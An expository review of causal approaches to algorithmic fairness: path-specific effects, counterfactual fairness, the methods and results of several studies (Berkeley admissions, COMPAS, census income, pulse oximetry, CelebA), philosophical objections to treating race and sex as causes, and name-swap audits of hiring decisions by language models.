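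- **Counterfactual direct effect:** the change for members of a given group if A went from a₀ to a₁ while the mediators kept their values under a₀.
- **Counterfactual indirect effect:** the change for members of a given group if A stayed at a₀ while the mediators took their values under a₁.
- **Counterfactual spurious effect:** the difference that would remain between the groups if A were a₀ for everyone.

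The direct and indirect effects are Pearl's natural effects, calculated within a group. The parts combine as follows, where both effects are averages over the people who actually have A = a₁:

gap = spurious effect + indirect effect of a₀ → a₁ − direct effect of a₁ → a₀

The minus sign appears for the same reason as in Pearl's formula for the total effect. In linear models, the gap is the sum of the three effects.

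Zhang and Bareinboim give the example of a company that hires based only on education, in an imagined society where education makes people less religious. Believers are therefore hired less often. In their simulation, the hiring rates of believers and non-believers differ by 100 percentage points, and the whole gap is spurious, because changing an applicant's beliefs would not change the decision along any path. The company does not use religion in any of the three causal senses, so a court that objected to the gap would have to object to the use of education or to unequal access to it.

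The reverse can also happen. In another of their simulations, the gap was close to zero even though the direct and indirect effects were each about 0.8 in size.

This division helps explain a gap, but it is too coarse for the employer. The indirect effect of 3 combines the influence through experience with the influence through wording, and the employer accepts only the first.

### Choosing the paths and the people

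Wu and colleagues combine the choice of paths with a choice of people. Let π be the chosen paths and o the known facts about a person or group. Their path-specific counterfactual effect is

P(Ŷ = y with A = a₁ along π and A = a₀ elsewhere | o) − P(Ŷ = y with A = a₀ | o)

A predictor meets their requirement if this difference is zero, or at most a chosen tolerance τ in size. Different choices of o and π give many of the earlier definitions:

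| Requirement | Known facts o | Paths π |
|---|---|---|
| No total effect on the population | none | all |
| No direct discrimination in the population | none, or the value of A | A → output |
| Counterfactual fairness | A and all the other recorded features | all |
| No indirect discrimination against an individual | A and all the other recorded features | chosen indirect paths |

Wu and colleagues believed they were the first to study the requirement in the last row. It is among the hardest to check because it can involve both a recanting witness and the difficulty of inferring an individual's background factors from their record.

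When the data do not determine an effect, their method computes the range of values that fit the data. It sorts people into types according to how each variable would respond to its direct causes. The lender's example has four types: people who would work full time as either sex, only as a man, only as a woman, or never. The shares of the types are unknown, but they must agree with the observed rates of full-time work, which are two thirds for men and one third for women.

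The effect through hours and income equals the share of people who would work full time only if they were women. This share can range from zero to one third, so the two populations above are the extremes. Because the range includes both zero and positive values, the data can neither refute nor establish the claim of no effect along this path.

### How many people a path harms

The average effect along a path can be zero even when the treatment helps some people and harms others through that path. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, therefore ask what fraction of people a treatment harms directly and what fraction it harms through a mediator. Their example has two groups of equal size. The middle column shows the outcome when the treatment has acted directly but the mediator has not yet responded.

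| Group | Without treatment | Direct effect only | Direct and indirect effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The treatment leaves everyone's final outcome unchanged. The direct path harms everyone in Group 1 and benefits everyone in Group 2 by the same amount, and the indirect path does the reverse. The average effect along each path is therefore also zero.

Randomised trials can only put limits on these fractions, because each fraction depends on comparing two outcomes for the same person. If 70% of people would have a good outcome under one condition and 60% under another, changing from the first condition to the second harms at least 10% of them and at most 40%. For outcomes on a scale, the lower limit is the largest increase in the share of people at or below any single threshold. Yan and colleagues narrow the limits by calculating them separately for people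 with different background characteristics and then averaging the results.

They applied the method to Moving to Opportunity, a US experiment that offered housing vouchers to low-income families. The mediator was neighbourhood poverty and the outcome was adults' psychological distress. Earlier studies had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average.

| Path | Estimated share of adults harmed |
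|---|---|
| Direct | 31.9% to 45.9% |
| Through neighbourhood poverty | 4.2% to 93.5% |
| Total | 33.7% to 48.2% |

The direct estimate counts any increase in distress, however small, so it is less alarming than it sounds. "Direct" here also covers every route other than neighbourhood poverty, such as the disruption of moving. The estimates also assume that no hidden factor influences both neighbourhood poverty and distress, which the experiment could not guarantee because it did not assign poverty levels at random. The range for indirect harm is so wide that it is almost uninformative.

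Direct harm is much easier to measure for a predictive model that always gives the same output for the same inputs. An auditor can run the model twice on the record of each person with A = 0, once unchanged and once with A set to 1, and calculate the fraction of outputs that get worse. If no common cause links A to the other inputs, this fraction also holds for the whole population. Indirect harm remains uncertain even for a fully known model, because it depends on what the same person's other features would have been under both values of A.

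## Choosing the forbidden paths and training a model to respect them

A causal graph shows which paths lead from a feature to a model's output, but people have to decide which are acceptable. Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the standard example. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) gives admission rates of 45.5% for men and 30.4% for women among 4,526 applicants. Peter Bickel and others showed in 1975 that women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. Kilbertus and colleagues note that women had a slightly higher chance of admission than men after adjusting for department.

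Two imaginary departments can reproduce the gap. Suppose one admits 60% of its applicants and the other 20%, whatever their sex. If about 64% of the men but only 26% of the women apply to the first, the overall rates match Berkeley's. Sex then has no direct effect on admission, but an effect of about 15 percentage points through the choice of department.

Chiappa and Gillam consider this path fair, and many people would agree, since applicants choose where to apply. The path would seem much less fair if women avoided a department because its staff discouraged them, or if the university funded fewer places in the subjects women prefer. But the records of sex, department and decision would be exactly the same. A survey might reveal why applicants chose as they did, but someone would still have to judge whether the reason makes the path acceptable.

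### Two default rules

Judging every path separately is laborious, so Kilbertus and colleagues label variables instead. They describe two possible defaults:

- **Sceptical:** every path from the protected attribute to the prediction is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it.
- **Benevolent:** every path is allowed unless it runs through a proxy.

The employer in the previous section accepted the influence of sex through experience but not through the wording of applications. Suppose the model also receives applicants' hobbies, which nobody has labelled. With experience as the resolving variable and wording as the proxy, the two rules give these results:

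| Path from sex to the score | Sceptical rule | Benevolent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | forbidden | allowed |
| Through experience | allowed | allowed |
| Through wording | forbidden | forbidden |
| Through hobbies | forbidden | allowed |

The rules differ only in how they treat unlabelled paths. An oversight in labelling makes the model lose useful information under the sceptical rule and allows it to discriminate under the benevolent rule.

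If no variable is resolving, the sceptical rule forbids every path from the attribute to the prediction. If the real outcome is the only resolving variable, the attribute may affect the prediction only through that outcome. Kilbertus and colleagues compare this to equalized odds, a statistical criterion that requires predictions to be independent of the attribute among people with the same real outcome.

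Labels on variables are less precise than labels on paths. The regulator in the previous section accepted the use of working hours but objected to the path from hours through income to the score. Calling hours a resolving variable would permit both. Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a full treatment would require judging each path, but think resolving variables and proxies cover most relevant cases.

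One objection to path-specific fairness is that all of the moral judgement lies in deciding which paths to label acceptable. Once someone has labelled department choice acceptable, only calculation remains, and a university can clear its own admissions model by choosing the label that gives that result. Advocates mostly concede that the moral judgement lies in the labels. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, call the choice of paths a "domain specific issue". A fitness test may be a fair requirement for construction work but not for accounting, even if sex affects the results equally in both. *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* (2018) also does not defend any particular choice.

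Their reply is, in effect, that someone has to make the judgement, and a labelled graph lets others dispute it. A rule of equal admission rates also involves a judgement about department choice, but doesn't mention departments. Kilbertus and colleagues add that having to write down causal assumptions encourages people to examine the data more closely. This is a good reply if the university publishes its labels, with reasons, before it calculates the effects. If it chooses them afterwards, the graph only makes the conclusion look more rigorous. The graph must also be right, because a missing arrow can hide a forbidden effect.

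### Why records alone cannot settle the question

Many audits use criteria, such as approval rates or error rates by group, that depend only on the joint distribution of the attribute, the features, the real outcome and the prediction, meaning how often each combination of values occurs. Kilbertus and colleagues call such criteria observational. They prove that no observational criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate possible predictor has an unresolved influence, even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving. The same holds for the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

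The proof compares two causal models that produce identical records. A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, Y is the real outcome and is also −1 or 1, and X₁ is a resolving variable. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and all the bell curves have standard deviation 1.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | bell curve centred at A + 1 with probability σ(2A), otherwise at A − 1 | A + X₂ |
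| X₂ | X₁ − A | bell curve centred at Y |
| Y | 1 with probability σ(2X₁) | 1 with probability σ(2A) |
| Best predictor uses | X₁ | A and X₂ |

For people with A = 1, both models draw X₁ from a bell curve centred at 2 with probability 88% and from one centred at 0 with probability 12%. Each record's chance of a good outcome (Y = 1) is also the same in both models. For example, it is 94% for someone with A = 1, X₁ = 1.4 and X₂ = 0.4.

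In the first model, A affects the best prediction only through X₁, so the prediction has no unresolved influence. In the second, A affects it directly and also through Y and X₂, and X₁ blocks neither path. But A + X₂ always equals X₁, so the two predictors give everyone the same score. If the predictor in the second model used X₁ as its only input, it would no longer have unresolved influence, but every score would stay the same.

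Records can still reveal unresolved influence under suitable conditions, as Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge. In the second model, A directly affects Y, yet Y is unrelated to A among people with the same X₁. This happens only because the numbers match exactly, which violates faithfulness, the assumption that effects do not cancel. An experiment would also separate the two models, since changing X₁ would change the outcome only in the first.

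### Constraining the effect while fitting

Once people have chosen the forbidden paths, the builder needs a way to train a model that respects them. Nabi and Shpitser limit the size of the forbidden effect during training:

1. Draw the causal graph, mark the forbidden paths and set limits on the effect along them.
2. Find a formula that gives this effect in terms of the data, and choose an estimator for it.
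3. Fit the model's equations to make the data as probable as possible, while keeping the estimated effect within the limits.
4. For a new person, use only those recorded values whose distribution the constraint did not alter, and average over the rest.

The fitted equations describe what Nabi and Shpitser call a "fair world", which resembles the real data as closely as the limits permit. Step 4 is necessary because new applicants come from the real world, so their records still contain the forbidden influence.

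This step can discard a lot of information. Suppose job performance in the employer's case averages A + D + P, where A is sex, D is experience and P is wording, and the employer forbids the direct path and the path through wording. With the simplest estimator, the method averages over both experience and wording. If the record contains nothing else, every man gets one score and every woman another, regardless of experience. Nabi and Shpitser regard some loss as unavoidable because they consider it discriminatory to use all the information as effectively as possible.

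They tested the method on the Broward County court records, predicting whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and on census data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000. For the court records, they forbade only the direct path from race. For the census data, they forbade the direct path from sex and all paths that start with sex affecting marital status. They measured effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect, and required the effect along the forbidden paths to lie between 0.95 and 1.05.

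| | Court records | Census |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden effect before the constraint | 1.3 | 3.16 |
| Accuracy without constraint | 67.8% | 82% |
| Accuracy with constraint | 66.4% | 72% |
| Accuracy after dropping the attribute | 64.0% | 82% |

On the court records, the constrained model was more accurate than a model without race as an input, in which race has no direct effect by definition. One likely reason is that the constraint only keeps the overall effect within a tolerance, so the model's predictions can still depend directly on race for particular defendants. Ruling out a direct effect on any individual would take a stricter constraint.

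Judged by the baseline in Chiappa and Gillam, the constrained model did no better on the census data than a dummy classifier, one that learns nothing from the individual records. They describe an accuracy of about 74% on the same data as the level of such a classifier.

Nabi and Shpitser also approximated the commercial COMPAS score with a model that does not use race, and reported a direct effect of 2.1, which they called severely discriminatory. They calculated this number in a wider statistical model where the outcome can depend on race, but where the predictions without race must match their approximation. It is not the direct effect defined earlier, because the approximation does not take race as an input.

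The constraint also depends on an accurate estimate of the effect. In a simulation with 4,000 records, the true direct effect was 3.01, and a misspecified outcome equation gave an estimate of 2.7. Training with that equation brought the estimated effect into the required range of −0.5 to 0.5, but a more robust estimator still gave 3.07. Nabi and Shpitser therefore recommend estimators that do not depend on the outcome equation, particularly if the builder chooses that equation for its predictive accuracy.

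Sometimes no formula exists for step 2, for example because a hidden common cause affects a mediator and the outcome. Nabi and Shpitser suggest three responses: measure the hidden cause or a good stand-in for it, constrain a larger set of paths whose joint effect is identifiable, or constrain bounds on the effect. Constraining the larger set reliably limits the forbidden effect only if the additional effects don't have the opposite sign, since they could otherwise cancel it. They reject an earlier proposal to delete arrows until a formula exists, calling it "redefining success".

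### Correcting the record before predicting

Chiappa and Gillam leave the fitted equations alone and change the record instead. For a linear model, their method has three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factor for each mediator that carries forbidden influence.
2. Set the attribute to a baseline value along the forbidden arrows only, and recompute the mediators in causal order.
3. Predict from the corrected record.

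A man with experience D = 2.3 and wording P = 1.5 has an uncorrected predicted performance of 1 + 2.3 + 1.5 = 4.8. Because P = A + N_P, his background factor for wording is 0.5. With women as the baseline, his corrected wording score is 0.5 and the direct contribution of his sex is 0. His experience stays at 2.3 because the employer accepts that path, so the corrected prediction is 2.3 + 0.5 = 2.8.

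Women's records need no correction, so the rule for everyone is D + P − A. This is the employer's model f from the previous section. Correcting the record is therefore another way to build a cancellation, and it requires the employer to know each applicant's sex. Unlike the constrained method in this example, it keeps each applicant's experience and the part of the wording score that sex does not influence.

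The order in step 2 matters when mediators influence each other. If wording also affected an interview rating, the employer would have to recompute the rating from the corrected wording score. Otherwise, part of the forbidden influence would remain in the rating.

The method fails if the equations are wrong. For example, if sex affects wording in a way that the fitted line does not capture, the inferred background factor absorbs the missing part and still carries information about sex after the correction. To address this, Chiappa and Gillam give each corrected mediator a hidden variable, which a neural network infers from the record. During training, they add a penalty if the inferred values have different distributions for men and women. The penalty removes an obvious sign of error, but each person's counterfactual record remains uncertain even when the distributions are equal.

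They tried the method on three datasets. In the Berkeley data, they altered the decisions to favour men and then tried to remove this direct effect while keeping the path through department. A model that used sex and department was 71.6% accurate, and one that used only department was 67.9%. Their method reached 67.1%, so passing the department through a hidden variable and back lost little information. In this case, leaving out sex would have been easier and slightly more accurate.

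The census test used the same features and forbidden paths as Nabi and Shpitser's. The penalty began after 5,000 training steps. In the table, a larger mismatch means a greater difference between men and women in the hidden variable for marital status.

| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.9% | 81.7% | 610.9 |
| 8,000 | 82.9% | 80.2% | 6.7 |
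| 15,000 | 82.7% | 79.4% | 3.0 |
| 20,000 | 80.6% | 74.0% | 3.2 |

At 8,000 to 15,000 training steps, the correction lowered accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 10 for the constrained method. Longer training eliminated this advantage without further reducing the mismatch. Chiappa and Gillam did not report how much of the forbidden effect remained, so their results compare the methods' accuracy, not how well they removed the effect.

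On German credit records, the correction lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point. The test set had only 300 applicants, so one percentage point is three people.

### What it costs to close a path

A builder who can train models with different paths closed can also compare the costs. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, define the path-specific excess loss as the increase in expected error when a builder closes another path:

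PSEL(S → S′) = E[L(Ŷ_S′, Y)] − E[L(Ŷ_S, Y)]

Here S is the set of effects already removed, S′ is the larger set, L measures the error, and Ŷ_S is the most accurate predictor with the effects in S removed. The effects outside S must stay as large as they are in the real outcome. Without this condition, a model could make up for a removed effect by exaggerating one that remains.

Suppose the real outcome in the running example is A + 2X, and U is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. When A is not an input, the condition on open paths requires a weight of 2 on X, while ordinary regression gives 2.2. The table shows the best linear predictions under these rules.

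| Effects removed | Prediction | Added mean squared error | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A + 2X | 0 | 3 |
| Direct | 0.5 + 2X | 0.25 | 2 |
| Indirect | 1 + A | 5 | 1 |
| Both | 1.5 | 6.25 | 0 |

Removing the direct effect adds 0.25 to the error if the builder does it first, but 1.25 if the builder has already removed the indirect effect. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all possible orders, which gives 0.75 for the direct effect and 5.5 for the indirect one. They then divide the reduction in the gap by the added error. This ratio is clearly higher for the direct effect, so removing it gains more equality for a given loss of accuracy.

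The total increase in error also depends on whether the builder requires each effect to be zero or only their sum. The counterfactually fair prediction from earlier, 1.5 + 2X − 2A, adds only 2.25 to the error instead of 6.25, because its two effects cancel.

Plečko and Bareinboim trained neural networks with a penalty on the unwanted effects and applied the method to several real datasets. They also removed the spurious effect, which comes from common causes. For the court records and a dataset of credit card customers, they measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random person who reoffended or defaulted above a random person who did not.

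| Data and attribute | Effect removed | Loss of AUROC | Reduction in group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court records, race | Indirect | about 12% | 5% |
| Court records, race | Spurious | 6% | 3% |
| Credit cards, sex | Indirect | 5% | 1.5% |

Removing the direct effect barely lowered AUROC in either dataset, and the same was true of the spurious effect in the credit data, because these effects were already close to zero. For the court records, Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that removing the spurious effect narrows the gap most for each point of AUROC lost. Its advantage is small in the rounded figures, at 0.5 points of gap per point of AUROC, compared with about 0.4 for the indirect effect.

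In a third analysis, of salaries in the 2018 US census, removing the indirect effect of sex again reduced accuracy the most, while removing the direct effect gave the largest reduction in disparity relative to the accuracy lost. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension from a causal perspective. However, they measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If discrimination influenced those outcomes, as it may have with salaries, part of the lost accuracy comes from no longer predicting the discrimination.

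Choosing which paths to close requires a judgement about which effects are justified, beyond measuring how much predictive performance is lost by closing them. In Plečko and Bareinboim's credit analysis, an imaginary bank consults a regulatory expert and decides that the indirect effect is justified because the mediators reflect customers' spending behaviour, so it keeps the unconstrained model. But the mediators include marital status, education and employment as well as financial history, and the bank's reason hardly applies to marital status. If the bank had labelled each mediator separately as justified or not, it might have accepted financial history and closed the path through marital status.

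### Pulse oximeters and ventilation in intensive care

Path-specific effects can also describe human decisions. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, tend to read too high for patients with dark skin, so a normal reading may hide a dangerous lack of oxygen. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated how much these errors affect whether patients in intensive care receive invasive ventilation, and for how long.

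Their graph has five groups of variables:

- **Race:** white or Black.
- **Background:** age, sex and measures of illness before admission to intensive care.
- **Other measurements (W):** laboratory results, vital signs and similar data collected after admission.
- **Oxygen measurements (V):** the oximeter reading, the more accurate value from an arterial blood sample, and the difference between them.
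- **Decision:** whether the patient received invasive ventilation, or how long the first episode lasted.

Race can affect the decision directly, through W, or through V. In the main version of the graph, W also affects V. The path of interest runs from race to V to the decision. To estimate its effect, Zhang and colleagues compared the expected decision for Black patients with what it would have been if their oxygen measurements had followed the pattern for white patients with the same background and the same W. This comparison requires that W and V have no hidden common cause.

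The analysis used 37,222 admissions from eICU, a database of hospitals across the United States, and 4,897 from MIMIC-IV, which covers one Boston hospital. All patients stayed for at least 24 hours and had at least one oximeter reading followed within five minutes by a matching blood measurement. The table gives the estimated effects for Black patients compared with white patients, with 95% intervals.

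| | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation rate (percentage points) | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Ventilation time (hours) | +2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

The effect on whether patients received ventilation was very small, but the effect on its duration was larger, particularly in Boston. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may rely on other information when deciding whether to start ventilation. They also found that leaving out W, as an earlier study had done, could reverse the direction of the estimated effect.

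The intervals come from 500 random resamples of the data, so they do not include uncertainty about the graph. A hidden illness that affects both laboratory results and blood oxygen would invalidate the estimates, however many patients the databases contained.

The choice of V also makes the results harder to interpret. V includes both the true oxygen level and the device's error, so the path carries real differences in patients' oxygen as well as false readings. Most people would object if a faulty device changed a patient's treatment, but doctors are supposed to respond to the true oxygen level. The extra 7.4 hours in Boston could come from either the device's error or real differences in oxygen.

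## What counts as the feature

The pulse-oximeter study put patients' true oxygen levels and the device's errors into one variable, and that choice determined what its estimates meant. Every definition of non-use depends on choices like this. For example, a direct effect is one that doesn't pass through any of the listed mediators, so its meaning depends on which mediators the researcher lists.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, show how much the list matters. They studied a neural network that judges from a photograph whether a person is young. The photographs came from CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities with yes-or-no labels such as "young", "grey hair" and "glasses". The network receives only pixels, so youth can affect its output only by changing how the person looks. Bjøru and colleagues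 compare three causal graphs of this process:

- **No mediators named:** youth affects the image, and the image determines the output. The whole effect counts as direct.
- **Grey hair and glasses named:** part of the effect passes through these two features, and only the rest is direct.
- **All physical features named:** every influence of youth on the image passes through a named feature, so the direct effect is zero.

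The image itself does not count as a mediator here. Suppose that being old instead of young raises a network's "old" score by 3 points: 1 through grey hair, 0.5 through glasses, and 1.5 through wrinkles and everything else in the picture.

| Mediators named | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Grey hair | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Grey hair and glasses | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
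| All physical features | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The network, the photographs and the people are the same in every row.

Bjøru and colleagues derived the fall to zero from the graphs rather than measuring it, but their experiments show what happens with a few named mediators. They used a second network to alter photographs and calculated how often a change would be enough to reverse a classification. The table compares the results when the mediators respond to the change and when they are held fixed. The last row comes from a separate network that judges attractiveness. In that case, makeup can alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows.

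| Change | People | Mediators respond | Mediators stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young to old | everyone classified as young | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Young to old | one woman classified as young | 12.1% | 0% |
| No makeup to makeup | young women classified as unattractive | 41.0% | 35.3% |

For the group in the first row, grey hair and glasses hardly mattered as mediators, because ageing the rest of the face was nearly always enough. But the network still classified the woman in the second row as young after the alteration had aged her face, unless she also had grey hair or glasses. For her, youth has no direct effect if the list includes those two features, and a direct effect of 12.1% if the list is empty.

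These figures depend on a causal graph in which a language model helped choose the arrow directions, and on the quality of the altered pictures. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures of grey hair were comparatively poor, which may have influenced the results.

A claim of "no direct effect" is therefore incomplete without its list of mediators. A company that screens applicants by photograph could truthfully claim that sex has no direct effect on its scores, because sex acts only through jaw shape, hair length and other visible features. A critic could remove jaw shape from the list and find a direct effect, even though the scores would be the same.

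Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect because it does not depend on how finely the graph divides the route. This is correct as long as the graphs describe the same world. A graph can omit a mediator without changing the total effect, but omitting a common cause of youth and appearance could distort it. Someone who wants to know whether two people who look alike get the same score still needs the direct effect.

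Path-specific claims depend on the list even more, since nobody can forbid a path that the graph doesn't show. In the Berkeley case, a graph with a single arrow from sex to department choice cannot separate applicants' own preferences from discouragement by staff. Anyone who wants to allow the first and forbid the second has to add both as variables.

### Why an input entry escapes the problem

When the feature is one of a model's inputs, the program determines the list, which is all the other inputs. An analyst might add occupation to the causal graph between sex and income, but this wouldn't change the arguments of the model's function or its outputs.

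The direct effect still depends on what the other entries are. Suppose a lender's score equals income, so f(A, X) = X. A programmer then replaces income with R = X − A, the applicant's income relative to what is typical for their sex, and rewrites the score as g(A, R) = A + R. Every applicant gets the same score as before. The table shows a man with an income of 1.4.

| Version | Score as recorded | Score with the entry for sex flipped |
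|---|---|---|
| f(A, X) = X | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| g(A, R) = A + R, flipped after R is computed | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| g(A, R) = A + R, flipped before R is computed | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In the last row, the flip also changes R from 0.4 to 1.4, which makes up for the lower value of A. An auditor should therefore report where in the system they flipped the entry. The application form is usually the best place to flip it, because its contents don't depend on how the programmer arranged the later steps.

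### The objection that sex and race are not switches

Unlike flipping an entry, changing sex in the world requires a theory of what sex is. Several critics argue that the change these definitions call for makes no sense, not only that experimenters can't assign people a race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, accepts that there are ways around that practical problem. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. Kohler-Hausmann objects that such a test treats race as a set of outward signs, when it is a social position that those signs mark.

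Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the argument as a series of premises before answering it. With one step divided in two, it runs as follows:

1. Someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if their race causes worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is possible, at least in principle, to change race separately from the other variables. This requirement is called modularity.
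3. Race is socially constructed, and social facts about such things as names, schooling and housing are part of what it consists in.
4. Changing race therefore changes some of these other variables by definition, and not as a causal consequence, so race is not modular.
5. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

The second premise follows from how interventions work, since do(A = a) replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. The third is the most contested. Some philosophers hold that race consists only of appearance and ancestry, even though society gives these their importance. On that view, schooling and housing can still be ordinary effects of race.

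Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use Catholicism to explain the difference between a part and an effect. Suppose a graph has an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". The rules of causal models then allow an intervention that sends every Catholic to a synagogue on Saturdays while "Catholic" keeps its meaning and all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd because Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Their claim is about the category as a whole, and they accept that an individual Catholic can stop going to Mass.

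They make the same argument about the Berkeley admissions. The direct effect of sex compares men and women with department choice held fixed. But they argue that if people see mathematics as a male subject, that perception is part of what sex means in our society. How women would fare if both sexes applied to mathematics equally often is then a question about a different society, and the answer may not show whether admissions discriminate in this one.

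Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also ask why discrimination is a distinctive wrong. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but nobody would want a law against it. Rejecting women is different because sex is linked to careers, income and status throughout society. If sex were only a bodily trait, they argue, a causal arrow from sex to admission would be no more troubling than one from earlobes to admission.

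This argument explains why people care about sex and not earlobes, but it doesn't establish the third premise. Social facts can make an arrow important without being part of the variable at its start. For example, "sex" in a graph could mean the sex recorded at birth, while the history of women's exclusion explains why its effect on admission matters.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, direct the objection at counterfactual fairness. They consider three views of race: that it is biological, that it does not exist, and that it is socially constructed. They think only the biological view is compatible with treating race as a variable that someone can switch for one person, and that this view is scientifically outdated.

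Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness changes a person's race and lets everything downstream of race change as well. Part of Kasirzadeh and Smart's criticism is mistaken because they describe counterfactual fairness as changing race while everything else about the person stays the same, which fits a direct effect better. They make a stronger point when they ask how anyone knows which facts about a person do not depend on race. They recommend that builders state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and why they kept particular facts fixed.

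The objection affects the three kinds of claim differently. Suppose lower pay is part of what it is to be a woman in a given society. Changing sex while holding income fixed then changes only part of the category, and the lender's direct effect of zero is the effect of only that part. A total effect is less vulnerable because income changes whether it is a part of sex or a consequence of it. The analyst must still decide what stays the same, but does not have to distinguish the parts of sex from its effects. Path-specific effects are the most demanding because the analyst must make that distinction for every variable along a path.

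### Replies to the objection

Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for a combination of narrower interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry out all of them. For example, putting different names on job applications changes how employers perceive an applicant's race. Kusner and colleagues also call it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, since people call a decision unfair on the basis of a plausible causal chain from race or sex to that decision.

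Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this reply because there is no agreed perception of race to intervene on. Their objection is fair if the analyst never says which narrower interventions the shorthand covers. Two analysts who include different interventions may then calculate different total effects, so the problem of what to put on the list remains. If the analyst does specify the interventions, each can be as well defined as a change of name, and others can dispute which ones are included.

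Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on proxies for race and gender, such as names, visual features or the language spoken at home, rather than on race and gender themselves. They add that a model often receives only an imperfect measurement of the protected attribute. Intervening on proxies makes the question more manageable, but the answer covers only the proxies tested, because a model that ignores names may still respond to language.

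Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) write that the predominant view in causal inference research is that the variable of interest is perceived race, and that many people equate its effect with disparate treatment. If the two are equivalent, studies of that effect could establish or discredit claims of discrimination in court.

Mossé and colleagues keep race itself as a cause, but place it at a different level from the facts that make it up. Their analogy is a bird trained to peck at anything red. Crimson is not an effect of red, and nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its exact shade. But "red causes pecking" is still true, because every change from a shade of red to a shade of blue stops the bird from pecking. Likewise, changing someone's race means changing some set of lower-level facts so that the person would count as a member of another race. The effect of race is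 well defined if all such changes have the same or nearly the same result.

This condition can fail. If the bird pecked only at scarlet, the effect of changing an object from red to blue would depend on the original shade. The condition also fails for the woman in Bjøru and colleagues' experiment. The network classified her as young if she aged without grey hair or glasses and as old if she aged with either, so the effect of age on her classification has no single value until someone specifies how she ages.

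Mossé and colleagues' method requires the analyst to write down which facts make up race, so that others can challenge the answer. They don't claim to settle the question themselves. That is enough to reject the conclusion that causal models can't represent discrimination at all. By relying on the analyst's answer, they also concede the critics' best point, that data alone cannot determine where the category ends and its effects begin.

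### Language models: an attribute with no entry

A language model that screens job applications receives text with no entry for race that an auditor could change or a builder could delete. But a name, pronoun, college or club can suggest the applicant's race or sex, so an auditor has to choose which of these to change.

Most audits change the name, a method that researchers developed to study human employers. In an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, which Mossé and colleagues discuss, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more interview invitations than similar résumés with Black-sounding names. Kohler-Hausmann agrees that such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination. She thinks they are convincing because people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the experiments isolate the effect of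 race.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied the method to language models. They used 111 real information technology résumés and gave each one names that suggested a Black or white, male or female applicant. The model decided whether to invite the applicant to an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results average over all four.

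With a simple prompt, the gap in interview rates between Black and white names was below 2 percentage points in all four open-weight models. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details to the prompt, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

| Models | Prompt | Gap in favour of Black names (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | simple | 2 |
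| Mistral Small 24B | with details about Meta | 11 |
| GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | with details about Meta, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 |
| The same three | with details about Meta, reasoning before the answer | none measurable |

The gap returned when the prompt asked for reasoning and told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

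Other audits found smaller gaps. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by Jiafu An and others (2025), which included job descriptions and locations and found differences of 1 to 2% by race and gender. All the models Karvonen and Marks tested now have successors, so their results apply to those models and not the current ones. The more lasting lesson is that the effect depends on context. A name swap measures a controlled direct effect with the rest of the prompt held fixed, so a zero in one prompt does not establish a zero in another, and nobody can test every possible prompt.

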